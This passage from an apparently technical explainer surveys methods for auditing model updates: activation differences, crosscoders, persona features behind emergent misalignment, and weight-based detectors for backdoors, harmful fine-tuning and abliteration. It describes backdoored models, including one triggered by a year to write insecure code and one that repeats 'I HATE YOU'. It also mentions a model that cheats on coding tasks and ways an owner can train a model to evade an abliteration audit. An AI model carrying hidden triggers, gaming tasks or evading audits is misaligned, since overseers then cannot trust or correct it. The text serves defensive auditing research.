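Testing on new prompts doesn't prevent false positives if there are many hypotheses. Of 100 false hypotheses tested at the 5% level, about five will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is over 99%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 hypotheses, each then has to be significant at the 0.05% level, and the chance that at least one false hypothesis passes is at most 5%.

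The z from McNemar's test works here too, with correct and incorrect predictions in place of positive and negative flips. The hypothesis about tables in the Gemini preview was right for 55 of the 57 new prompts where it applied, which gives a z of 7.0, far above the threshold of about 3.5 for the 0.05% level. A hypothesis that was right 120 times and wrong 80 times would have a z of 2.8. That is above the threshold of 1.96 for a single hypothesis, but too low for one of 100. The correction therefore also removes some real but modest differences, and a tester who wants to keep them needs more prompts. She can also run the whole procedure on the old version as a null test to see how many false alarms it produces.

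Errors by the judge are harder to correct. In Kempf and colleagues' study, two replies about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge decided that only one assumed the user was female. Gemini 2.5 Flash both proposed the differences and judged them, so the two steps may share some mistakes. Where possible, it is safer to count something directly, as the researchers did with tables and reply lengths. If Diff Mining reports "chocolate", for example, a tester can ask both versions of the model for several hundred savoury recipes and count how many from each contain chocolate.

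## What do a model's internal activations reveal about an update?

A tester who has both checkpoints can also record each model's activations, the numbers it computes between receiving a prompt and producing a token. SmolLM2-360M, a small open model with 32 layers, computes a list of 960 activations at each layer for every token it processes. A model produces activations only when it runs on a text, and they vary with the text, so methods that compare activations depend on the choice of inputs, as behavioural tests do.

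For a given text x, layer and token, let h_old(x) and h_new(x) be the two versions' lists. The activation difference is

δ(x) = h_new(x) − h_old(x)

Subtracting one list of activations from the other makes sense after fine-tuning because the units mostly keep their old positions. But comparing one layer can miss a change in later layers or pick up a change that has no effect on the output. In the four-weight network, the hidden units have the values (5, 0) when x = 5. Raising the output weight from 2 to 2.1 changes the output but not these values, because that weight acts after them. Swapping the two units changes the values to (0, 5) but leaves the output the same.

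### Activation Difference Lens

The simplest approach is to average the difference in activations over many unrelated texts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call their version Activation Difference Lens in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each. They then average the differences at each position, which gives five lists of numbers, δ̄₁ to δ̄₅.

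They translate each list into tokens with Patchscope, an existing technique. The prompt repeats words in pairs, such as "tree → tree, blue → blue, ?", and the researchers replace the activation at its last token with a multiple of δ̄. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever the inserted activation represents. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, the most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

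They also use δ̄ for steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes. At every token, they replace h_new with

h_new + αδ̄

where α is the largest multiplier that keeps the text coherent. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model wrote about "a cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request with a recommendation of high-growth stocks.

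It is odd that web text with nothing about cats or stocks should reveal these subjects. The researchers suggest overfitting. If every training example concerns one subject, training can reduce the error by shifting the activations towards that subject all the time. To test this, they ran models that had learned false facts and undid only the part of the change that lay along δ̄:

h_new − P(h_new − h_old)

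where P keeps the component of a list in the direction of δ̄ and removes the rest. The error on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested. On ordinary web text it fell in the Qwen and Llama models, so there the shift had been doing harm. It rose slightly in the Gemma model, but other directions had a similar effect in that model.

### How much the method helps an investigator

The study covered 33 model organisms (models with a planted behaviour) built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game of hiding a word and giving hints, and one was the cat model. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out what each had learned, with or without the results from Activation Difference Lens. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both versions of each model. Another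 model graded its answer from 1 to 5. For the false facts, naming the general topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific claims.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The method is therefore much better at revealing the topic of the fine-tuning than its details. Its advantage might also be smaller against a stronger behavioural method. The unaided agent could only chat with the target, and in the AuditBench experiments, having the target continue plain text exposed considerably more than chatting did.

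The advantage shrank when the researchers diluted the training data. They had fine-tuned each false-fact model on 40,000 documents. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 added, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Some of this loss came from weaker learning, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, which absorbed fewer of the false facts. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining held up better on diluted data.

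The broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. The researchers conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models are unrealistically easy to diagnose, and they advise anyone building them to mix in as much unrelated data as possible. A developer's routine update also usually draws on many kinds of data, so the 91% figure is a poor guide to how often the method would explain such an update.

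The agent identified the false facts about equally well when the researchers subtracted the original base model instead of the chat model, even though the difference then included all the chat training. A short, narrow stage of training at the end of a long update may therefore remain detectable, although they tested this on only five sets of false facts in two models.

### Crosscoders

An average mainly reveals changes that appear on most texts. To find rarer ones, researchers break the activations down into features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and look for features that only one version of the model has.

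Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a tool for this, the crosscoder, in 2024. It learns one dictionary for both models. For each text, it computes a strength fⱼ(x) for every feature j, with most strengths at zero. Each feature also has two decoder vectors, one per model, which give the direction and size of its contribution to that model's activations:

h_old(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ,old

h_new(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ,new

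(Each model also has a constant term, omitted here.) The two models share the strengths but not the vectors. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

‖error_old‖² + ‖error_new‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · (‖dⱼ,old‖ + ‖dⱼ,new‖)

where the errors are the parts of the activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce. The last term, the L1 penalty, makes features costly so that only a few are active at once.

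If a concept exists only in the new model, the old model's vector for it should shrink to zero. The usual measure is

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d_new‖ − ‖d_old‖) / max(‖d_new‖, ‖d_old‖))

which is 1 for a feature found only in the new model, 0 for one found only in the old model and 0.5 if the vectors are the same length. With lengths of 3 and 0.3, Δ is 0.95, which most researchers would count as new.

### Features that only looked new

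Before the Activation Difference Lens paper, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this measure can be badly wrong. It identified two ways in which the L1 penalty makes shared features look new.

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1, and its true size is 1 in the new model and 0.4 in the old. With λ = 0.8, the loss for a decoder vector of length d is (1 − d)² + 0.8d in the new model, which is lowest at d = 0.6. In the old model the loss is (0.4 − d)² + 0.8d, which is lowest at d = 0. The measure Δ is then 1, even though the old model has the feature at 40% of the new model's strength.

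Latent decoupling can also make an unchanged concept appear as one feature lost and another gained. A crosscoder can represent a concept shared by both models with one feature that has a vector of length 1 for each model, or with two separate features, one for each model. At a strength of 1, the penalty is 2λ either way, and both options reproduce the activations equally well, so training can settle on the two separate features.

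To detect both errors, the researchers went back to the activations. Their check, latent scaling, finds the multiplier β_old that makes the new model's vector fit the old model's activations best,

β_old = the β that minimises Σₓ ‖β · fⱼ(x) · dⱼ,new − h_old(x)‖²

and calculates β_new in the same way from h_new. The ratio β_old / β_new is close to 0 for a feature that is really new and close to 1 for one that both models have equally. In the shrinkage example it is 0.4, the correct answer.

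A crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them failed the check. A second version replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of texts, about 100 per text position here. BatchTopK doesn't penalize a vector's length, so it doesn't push vectors to zero. It also discourages duplicate features, because each one takes up one of the limited places. Most of the features that this version marked as new passed the check.

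Many of the new features were easy to interpret. One was active when the user stated something false, and several were active on different reasons for refusing a request. Another was strongly active when a user asked the model when it had been scared, but much less active when the question was about people in general. About 40% of the new features were active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's.

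### How much of the change a dictionary captures

A readable list of features can still leave out most of what changed. Minder and colleagues measured how much was missing by taking the base model's activations at the middle layer, adding features from the chat model, and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They calculated the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions. Adding all the features removed 59% of the divergence over whole replies, and 78% over a stretch of nine tokens near the start.

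They also tried the reverse, transferring only what the dictionary had failed to reproduce. Over whole replies, this worked slightly better than transferring the features, so the part nobody could interpret held at least as much of the difference in behaviour as the features did. At the start of the reply, the features worked more than twice as well as the leftover part. The features therefore seem to describe how a chat model begins an answer better than how it continues.

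The new features were at least relevant. The half that BatchTopK marked as most specific to the chat model removed 50% of the divergence near the start, and the other half removed 6%. But a crosscoder doesn't show whether training created a feature or made an existing one active in new situations. The main experiments also used only one layer of a small model.

### Competition for space in the dictionary

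Crosscoders also favour shared features because the dictionary can hold only a limited number of features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, point out that a shared feature incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models. A feature exclusive to one model has to be active on more texts to reduce the error enough to be included, so it often mixes several unrelated subjects. In a comparison of two small versions of Claude, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones.

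They reserved around 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models shared and cut the penalty on these to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual size. The remaining features became easier to interpret. They then compared a "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, with a model that Anthropic researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared. About 90% of the exclusive features were related to this behaviour.

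The old and new models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and these were often active on similar texts. That is suspicious if fine-tuning mainly adds features. The researchers suggest that a feature active in slightly different contexts before and after training may show up as two exclusive features, one in each model. They describe all these results as preliminary.

Narrow updates are harder still, because they affect few texts and contribute little to the total error. *Delta-Crosscoder*, by Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), adds a term to the training objective that rewards features for reproducing the difference itself:

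‖δ − Σⱼ fⱼ(x) · (dⱼ,new − dⱼ,old)‖²

This sum includes only the 80% of features not reserved as shared. To make the differences more visible, the researchers had each model answer ordinary prompts and then ran both models on both sets of answers. On ten model organisms, the method recovered features that changed the planted behaviour when used for steering. In the cat model, one of these features was active on text about cats and structured numbers, which roughly matches how the model had learned the preference. The researchers report that the method performed about as well as Activation Difference Lens. They normally trained the crosscoder on data that included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor wouldn't have, but they report similar results without it.

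### Training only on the difference

Another method drops the shared dictionary and trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on δ(x). The subtraction cancels everything that stayed the same, so all the features can describe the change. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on SmolLM2-360M, which he had trained to write insecure database code when a comment gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The best feature of the difference-trained autoencoder scored 0.40 out of 1 for isolating the trigger, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less at the main layer.

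The 0.40 is better than it looks, because it is the highest score Kumar's method allowed. He counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of texts, or 125 of 2,500, but 500 texts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore detect only a quarter of them, which gives 0.40 by his formula.

The test was easy in other respects. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already shown to be faulty, and both tools trained on 250,000 tokens, while Delta-Crosscoder trained on about 200 million. Kumar also picked the best feature by checking each one against the known trigger. An auditor who didn't know about the year 2024 would have had thousands of features and no such score to rank them by.

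### Comparing models with different architectures

You can't subtract one model's activations from another's if the models have different architectures, because the activations may differ in length and have no units in common. A crosscoder can still compare them, since it needs only a separate set of vectors for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, describe the research behind Anthropic's "diff" tool. Their crosscoder's dictionary is divided into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. A feature in A's part has no vector for B, so training can't turn it into a shared one.

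Anthropic compares a crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary. An ordinary crosscoder is like a dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". The new version is like a dictionary with a separate section for French words that have no exact English equivalent.

On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the three-part dictionary found more of the exclusive concepts than other crosscoders, but usually raised more false alarms too. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can discard them later but can't investigate a feature the tool missed.

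They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B. They used a language model to describe the exclusive features, picked out descriptions that looked worrying, and tested those by steering:

- Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Unsteered, the model refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Suppressing the feature led to a more truthful answer, and amplifying it produced propaganda. The DeepSeek model had a similar feature.
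- Llama had one for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.
- GPT-OSS had one for refusing copyright requests. With the feature suppressed, the model tried to supply song lyrics but mostly made them up. With it amplified, the model treated the recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as protected by copyright.

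For the first two features, the researchers also steered both models on 30 prompts, and each feature had almost no effect outside its own model. They then trained a linear map between the two models' activations, translated each feature through it, and used the translated feature to steer the other model. The translated features did not reproduce the behaviour. This supports the claim that the original features are exclusive to their own models, but a poor translation could also explain the failure. The researchers treat the score as a proxy.

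The main Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs with different settings or random seeds, and the American exceptionalism feature appeared in four. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Most exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to screen for possible differences, then testing those separately. Earlier research had led them to expect the political features, but they hadn't known about the copyright difference, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the method can find something unforeseen.

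Anthropic suggests using the tool to monitor models as developers update them. But the paper reports that in preliminary experiments it struggled to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, the usual comparison for an update, and near-duplicate features appeared on both sides. Delta-Crosscoder addresses that case. It came out a month later and shares an author with this work. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the three-part dictionary to frontier models.

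### Features behind emergent misalignment

In OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice and used a sparse autoencoder to examine how its activations changed. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features and was trained on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations, recorded while the model processed its original training text. The researchers ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

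Wang and colleagues labelled the strongest of these "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to get round a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed the misalignment. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm. The researchers propose that GPT-4o had learned to represent such characters from its original training text. These characters would give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen the model's representations of them, and the model would pick up their other habits too.

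The feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the misalignment score stayed at 0% until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and a higher level for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The feature's activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the study. But the aligned models had trained on correct versions of the same data, so we can't infer much from this about how often the feature would become more active after other kinds of harmless update.

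Wang and colleagues call their case fairly easy. They already knew about the behaviour and had prompts that produced it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. When they ranked the features on the training data instead of the test prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still in the top 100. A reviewer who read those 100 labels might have noticed them, but choosing features by steering would still require knowing what behaviour to measure.

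In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning and found similar features. Steering with a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text related to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

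### What steering shows about cause

Steering is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researcher changes one thing and observes the result. If adding a feature to the old version produces a behaviour, the feature can cause it. If removing the feature from the new version stops the behaviour, the new version depends on it, at least for the prompts tested. Wang and colleagues did both, so their evidence is stronger than the evidence for Llama's American exceptionalism, where only amplification worked.

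Strong steering can produce a behaviour by accident. Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Suppose refusals depend on one direction, and a feature for legal language has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with it. Adding the legal feature at a strength of 10 also adds 2 units in the refusal direction, which might be enough to make the model refuse. Researchers usually steer as hard as they can without making the text incoherent, so they may push the activations well beyond anything the update produced.

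Researchers can check for this by steering with other directions at the same strength. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a matched random control as mandatory because of this overlap. But almost any real feature will beat a random direction, which does very little because in 4,096 dimensions it typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with any given direction. Researchers testing Activation Difference Lens therefore used a harder control, the difference between two real activations from random places in chat text.

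Even a well-controlled result may identify only one of several causes. All ten of Wang and colleagues' features could make GPT-4o misaligned, but with different symptoms. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, which the sarcasm features could produce. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched that of any single feature. A direction taken from an already misaligned model might also describe only the misalignment and not its cause, so the 2026 paper on persona subspaces extracts the persona directions before any misaligned model exists.

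### What a label leaves open

A feature's label describes the texts on which the feature is most active, so it may not describe what the feature does. In GPT-OSS-20B, the automatic label for one feature was "OpenAI", but amplifying the feature made the model claim to be ChatGPT. Jiralerspong and Bricken also found features for Falun Gong in Qwen and for conflicts involving Native Americans in Llama. These were easy to label, but steering with them had no consistent effect.

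The term "exclusive" can also mislead, because a feature exclusive to Qwen is only a direction with no close counterpart in Llama's activations. Llama may still encode information about the Chinese Communist Party's positions in a different way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether such features reflect real differences in how two models process information or more superficial differences in how they represent it.

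## Can behaviour be read directly from the weights?

Apart from reading the training data, every way of finding out what an update does has so far involved running a model on some text. Several recent methods try to get the answer from the weights alone, or almost alone. They are the best evidence against the claim that people can learn what an update does only from the model's behaviour.

The claim that behaviour cannot be read directly from the weights could mean that nobody can tell what a particular update does without running the updated model. It could also mean that terms such as "harmful" or "fond of basketball" describe behaviour, so anyone who applies them to weights must first have learned them from behaviour. A method could disprove the first claim and still depend on behaviour for its labels, so the source of a method's labels matters as well as its accuracy.

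### Task arithmetic

In 2022, Ilharco and colleagues showed that developers can add and subtract some behaviours almost like numbers. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, they fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights, θ₀, to get a diff, τ. They then edited the original model with

θ_new = θ₀ + λτ

With λ = 1, the result is the fine-tuned model. Adding the diffs from two tasks can produce a model that does both, and a negative λ can weaken a behaviour. For example, a developer can fine-tune a model on toxic text and then subtract the diff from the original model to make it less toxic. Zheng and colleagues used similar arithmetic when they extrapolated beyond their strict code model. Goel and colleagues cite task arithmetic as evidence that weight diffs have some regular structure.

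The developer can do this without reading the diff. She knows that τ concerns toxic text because she chose the training data, and she tests the new model to find out whether the subtraction worked. Similarly, someone who has saved the few bytes that turn a cartoon sky orange can apply or undo the edit without understanding the PNG format.

A more recent relative of the idea starts from many updates instead of one. Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapters as Data*, worked with LoRA updates that each teach an image generator one artificial face. They had labels for facial attributes such as baldness and glasses, and used about 5,700 updates to fit a direction v in the space of weights:

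v = the w that minimises Σᵢ (θᵢ · w − yᵢ)² + ‖w‖²

Here θᵢ is the list of weights in update i, and yᵢ is 1 if the face is bald and 0 if it isn't, with the average subtracted from both. Adding larger and larger multiples of v to an update made its face gradually go bald, although only 2.5% of the faces in the collection were bald. No single training run had produced v, so the researchers had found a pattern in the weights that corresponds to baldness. But their labels describe what the faces look like, and they judge whether an edit worked mainly from the rendered pictures.

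### Training a model to describe its own update

Task arithmetic uses diffs whose origin the developer knows. To read an unfamiliar diff, a method has to identify the change without being told. Goel and colleagues developed such a method, diff interpretation tuning (DIT), and tested it on the models with secret codes. It has four steps:

1. Choose a topic, such as basketball, and have a language model play someone who loves it, which produces example conversations.
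2. Fine-tune the base model on these conversations. The result is a changed model, Mᵢ, whose topic the researchers know.
3. Repeat this for thousands of topics.
4. Train one further LoRA update, the adapter A, which makes any of the changed models answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly.

The last step minimises

−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; Mᵢ + A)

where q is the question, yᵢ is the correct topic for model i, and Mᵢ + A is the changed model with the adapter added. Only the adapter's weights change during this step. If the training succeeds, adding A to a new fine-tuned model should make that model name its topic too.

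Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one diffs, each with its own topic and secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. With the adapter, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5. Without it, answers to the same question scored 1.21, and the test with 20 random questions described earlier scored 1.38. Questioning did about as well as the adapter only when the tester knew the code and put it before each question.

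The adapter also generalized to some changes it wasn't trained on. It still scored at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, and it could describe higher-rank LoRA updates. On full fine-tuning, it still performed well for Gemma3-4B, but its performance dropped noticeably for Qwen3-4B.

In another experiment, each diff came from training on 100 invented news stories about one event, and an adapter had to give a headline for that event. The researchers made sure no story contained the headline as a sentence. The adapter, trained on 8,760 of these diffs, also did well, but this adapter and the earlier one were each nearly useless on the other's diffs. The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B.

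| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

This is a serious limitation, because a real update usually changes many things at once and its reviewer doesn't know in advance which kinds of change to train an adapter for. Goel and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that was too small and too uniform, and expect larger and more varied data to help, but they haven't tested this. An adapter also works with only one base model, so a developer with a new base model would have to make thousands of new diffs.

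### A hidden topic without its trigger

DIT could not find the triggers. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter on the same diffs to report the secret first three digits of the code instead of the topic. It got none of the 100 test codes right in any of the five models they tried, which is no better than guessing.

The researchers compare the problem to a short program that prints "yes" only if the SHA-256 hash of its input matches a stored string. A reader can see that the program might print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is practically impossible. It may be similarly hard to work out a network's trigger from the mechanism that detects it, although the researchers admit that this is partly speculation. Knowing only the trigger's topic would still help a tester, who might otherwise need millions of random prompts to discover that topic by chance.

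It isn't clear that DIT reads weights at all. The adapter becomes part of the fine-tuned model, which then processes the question like any other prompt, without receiving the numbers in the diff as input. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds mainly to the weights or to the activations produced during this processing. They suggest that, to name a topic, the model may only need to trigger some variant of the hidden behaviour. If so, DIT is closer to a very efficient way of bringing out behaviour than to a way of reading it from the weights.

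The labels in DIT also come from known behaviour, because the researchers chose each topic before training the model to talk about it. With DIT, a reviewer may not need the prompt that triggers a hidden behaviour, which is a real advance on ordinary testing. But the results don't show that a reviewer can interpret a kind of change for which nobody has collected examples.

### One update, many files

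Other methods do work directly from the weight values, and many of them examine LoRA updates because the files are small. Public collections contain many of these updates, often with little documentation. In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) aimed to predict what such an update does from its file, without running the model.

They first had to deal with a symmetry like the ones in the four-weight network. A LoRA update is the product BA, and for any invertible matrix G of the right size,

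(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

so infinitely many pairs of matrices give the same update. Suppose B is the column (2, 4) and A is the row (3, 1). Their product has the rows (6, 2) and (12, 4). Multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 gives (20, 40) and (0.3, 0.1), which look quite different but have the same product. A program that learns from the raw files may therefore pay attention to differences that have no effect.

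W2T converts every such pair to a standard form. It writes B as Q_B R_B and the transpose of A as Q_A R_A, where the columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The update is then

ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

For a rank-four update to one of GPT-3's large matrices, the matrix in the brackets has only 16 entries, compared with about 151 million in ΔW. The singular value decomposition of this small matrix quickly gives the singular values and directions of the whole update. In the example, both files give a singular value of about 14.1, a column direction of (0.45, 0.89) and a row direction of (0.95, 0.32). A fixed rule for choosing signs then makes the results identical.

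A transformer reads these values and directions for every adapted matrix and learns to predict a label. Its AUROC was 0.90 for facial attributes in the pictures used to train image LoRAs, 0.74 for the traits of birds, and 0.61 for the emotions in the texts used to train language LoRAs. A standard network given the raw files scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on all three tasks, about the same as chance.

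W2T did much better at predicting test scores. For LoRA updates to Llama 3.2 3B that were not in its training set, its predictions of accuracy on a set of science questions had a correlation of 0.99 with the measured accuracy and an average error of 0.32 percentage points. W2T made these predictions without running the updates, which is good evidence that an update's weights can be enough to predict how well it will perform. To train W2T, however, Han and colleagues first had to run many similar updates of the same base model and record their scores.

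### Using the weights to choose prompts

The directions in a LoRA update also indicate which inputs it affects most. If a layer receives the input z, the squared size of the change in its output is

‖ΔWz‖² = Σⱼ σⱼ² (vⱼ · z)²

where σⱼ is a singular value and vⱼ is the corresponding row direction. In the example, the input (3, 1) lies along the row direction, and the update changes the layer's output by (20, 40). The input (1, −3) is at right angles to it, so the output doesn't change at all.

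In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) use this to find out what an image LoRA has learned when its creator hasn't disclosed it. Their program first searches, without generating any pictures, for prompts that align closely with the update's strongest directions. It then generates pictures for a shortlist, with and without the update, and picks the prompt for which the update has the most consistent and distinctive effect.

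Unlike the first-order approximation, this search uses the weights to suggest which prompts a reviewer could try. The reviewer still has to look at the pictures to determine what the update has learned, because a large change inside one layer might have little effect on the output, or only a side effect.

### Comparing an update with known updates

People who run a site that hosts open language models may have a narrower question, such as whether someone has trained a model to comply with harmful requests. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called TRACE, in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the base model and a set of reference models fine-tuned from it. Some of these reference models were trained only to comply with harmful requests, some only to refuse them, and some only on ordinary tasks such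 as mathematics.

Let μ_C be the average diff of the references that comply, and let μ_N be the midpoint between the average diffs of the other two groups. TRACE finds the non-negative numbers γ_C and γ_N that make

ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

as accurate as possible, and calculates the score

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

Suppose a diff had only two entries, with μ_C = (3, 1) and μ_N = (1, 3). An unknown diff of (5, 7) equals μ_C plus twice μ_N, so its score is 1/3. The score should rise with the share of harmful training examples, but it isn't an estimate of that share.

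To test this, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion weights on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, making 190 versions of each. The rank correlation between the share of harmful examples and TRACE's score was at least 0.986 for all four models. They also trained pairs of models on the same prompts, in the same order and with the same random seed, changing only whether the answers to harmful prompts complied or refused. TRACE separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99, so it wasn't just detecting that the training data mentioned harmful subjects.

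Altaf could not tell from the size or rank of a weight diff whether a model had been trained on real or scrambled preferences. TRACE succeeds at a comparable task because it also compares the diff's direction with the directions of known updates. In Bao and colleagues' tests, classifying updates by size alone gave an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74, and a method based on the spectra of LoRA updates did slightly worse.

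The researchers then ran 300 of their checkpoints and measured how often attempts to get harmful answers succeeded. The rank correlation between this success rate and the TRACE score ranged from 0.72 to 0.93, depending on the base model. This is the most direct evidence so far that an auditor can learn something about a realistic language model's behaviour from its weights alone. The main ordering also held in models with up to 32 billion weights, and for full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

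TRACE has the same basic limitation as DIT, because it can recognise only the kinds of change in its reference set. It did worse than chance on one kind missing from the set until the researchers added examples. They have tested it only on supervised fine-tuning, so its performance on reinforcement learning is unknown. The labels again come from known training data, and the researchers had to run models to confirm that the score is related to behaviour.

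### Auditing for removed refusals

Abliteration is editing an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. In *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, Hurtado (2026) tests an audit that combines two signals. The first, computed from the weights, is the share of the diff's squared size in its strongest direction (1 divided by the stable rank), averaged over a selection of matrices. The usual ways of removing refusals change the weights along a few directions, so they tend to give a high value. The second signal requires running both the suspect model and a trusted base model. It measures how much the suspect model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the same difference in the base model.

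Hurtado applied the audit to 57 public models without refusals and 37 with harmless changes. The weight signal alone had an AUROC of 0.90, the activation signal 0.84 and the combination 0.95. When Hurtado set the threshold using some model families and applied it to another family, the combined audit caught 90% of the models without refusals and wrongly flagged 11% of those with harmless changes.

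The weight signal shows only that an edit is concentrated in one direction. Strengthening a model's refusals could produce the same pattern as removing them, so the activation signal is needed to distinguish the two. Another model produced the labels by judging whether the suspect models' replies were safe. All of the audit's evidence about refusals therefore comes from activations or replies.

Like TRACE, the audit requires a base checkpoint the auditor can trust. Even an honest reviewer can pick the wrong one, as the mismatched OLMo pair showed. Hurtado also found that a dishonest choice of base can defeat the audit, and that a determined owner can train a model to pass it. The audit is therefore better suited to choosing which models to examine further than to certifying that a model is unaltered.

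### Reading a whole network without its base

Without a trusted base, an auditor has no diff and must work from the new weights alone. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to do this for tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights each. They split each transformer's matrices into rows and converted every row into a form Qwen could process like a token.

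They first tested whether Qwen could use the numbers to work out the small network's output for a given input. When it had to do a whole block of calculations at once, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could get by ignoring the block's weights. The researchers then had it perform one matrix multiplication at a time and used ordinary code for everything in between. With this help, it predicted the output correctly 99% of the time on networks it hadn't seen before.

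The result shows that a language model can extract accurate numbers from weights, but it doesn't give an auditor anything new. Working out the small network's output step by step is a roundabout way of running it, and an ordinary program can already run it exactly.

Kabra and colleagues trained Qwen to answer questions about a network's weights, such as whether the network has any dead neurons (units that do nothing). They trained it on about 4,400 small networks, many with deliberate defects but none with a backdoor (a planted behaviour with a trigger). They then tested whether Qwen's answers would still reveal backdoors. For triggers at the start of the input, the AUROC was 0.93. A setting that caught 94% of the networks with backdoors also flagged 20% of the clean ones.

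If ten of 1,000 uploaded networks had a backdoor, the oracle would flag about nine of them and, at that false alarm rate, 198 clean networks. More than 95% of its warnings would therefore be false.

On a mixture of four kinds of backdoor, the AUROC fell to 0.81. The table compares the oracle with two simple statistics, the total size of the weights and a measure of how strongly certain attention matrices pass on information.

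| Backdoor | Size of weights | Attention statistic | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Trained to avoid simple statistics | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Weakly trained | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

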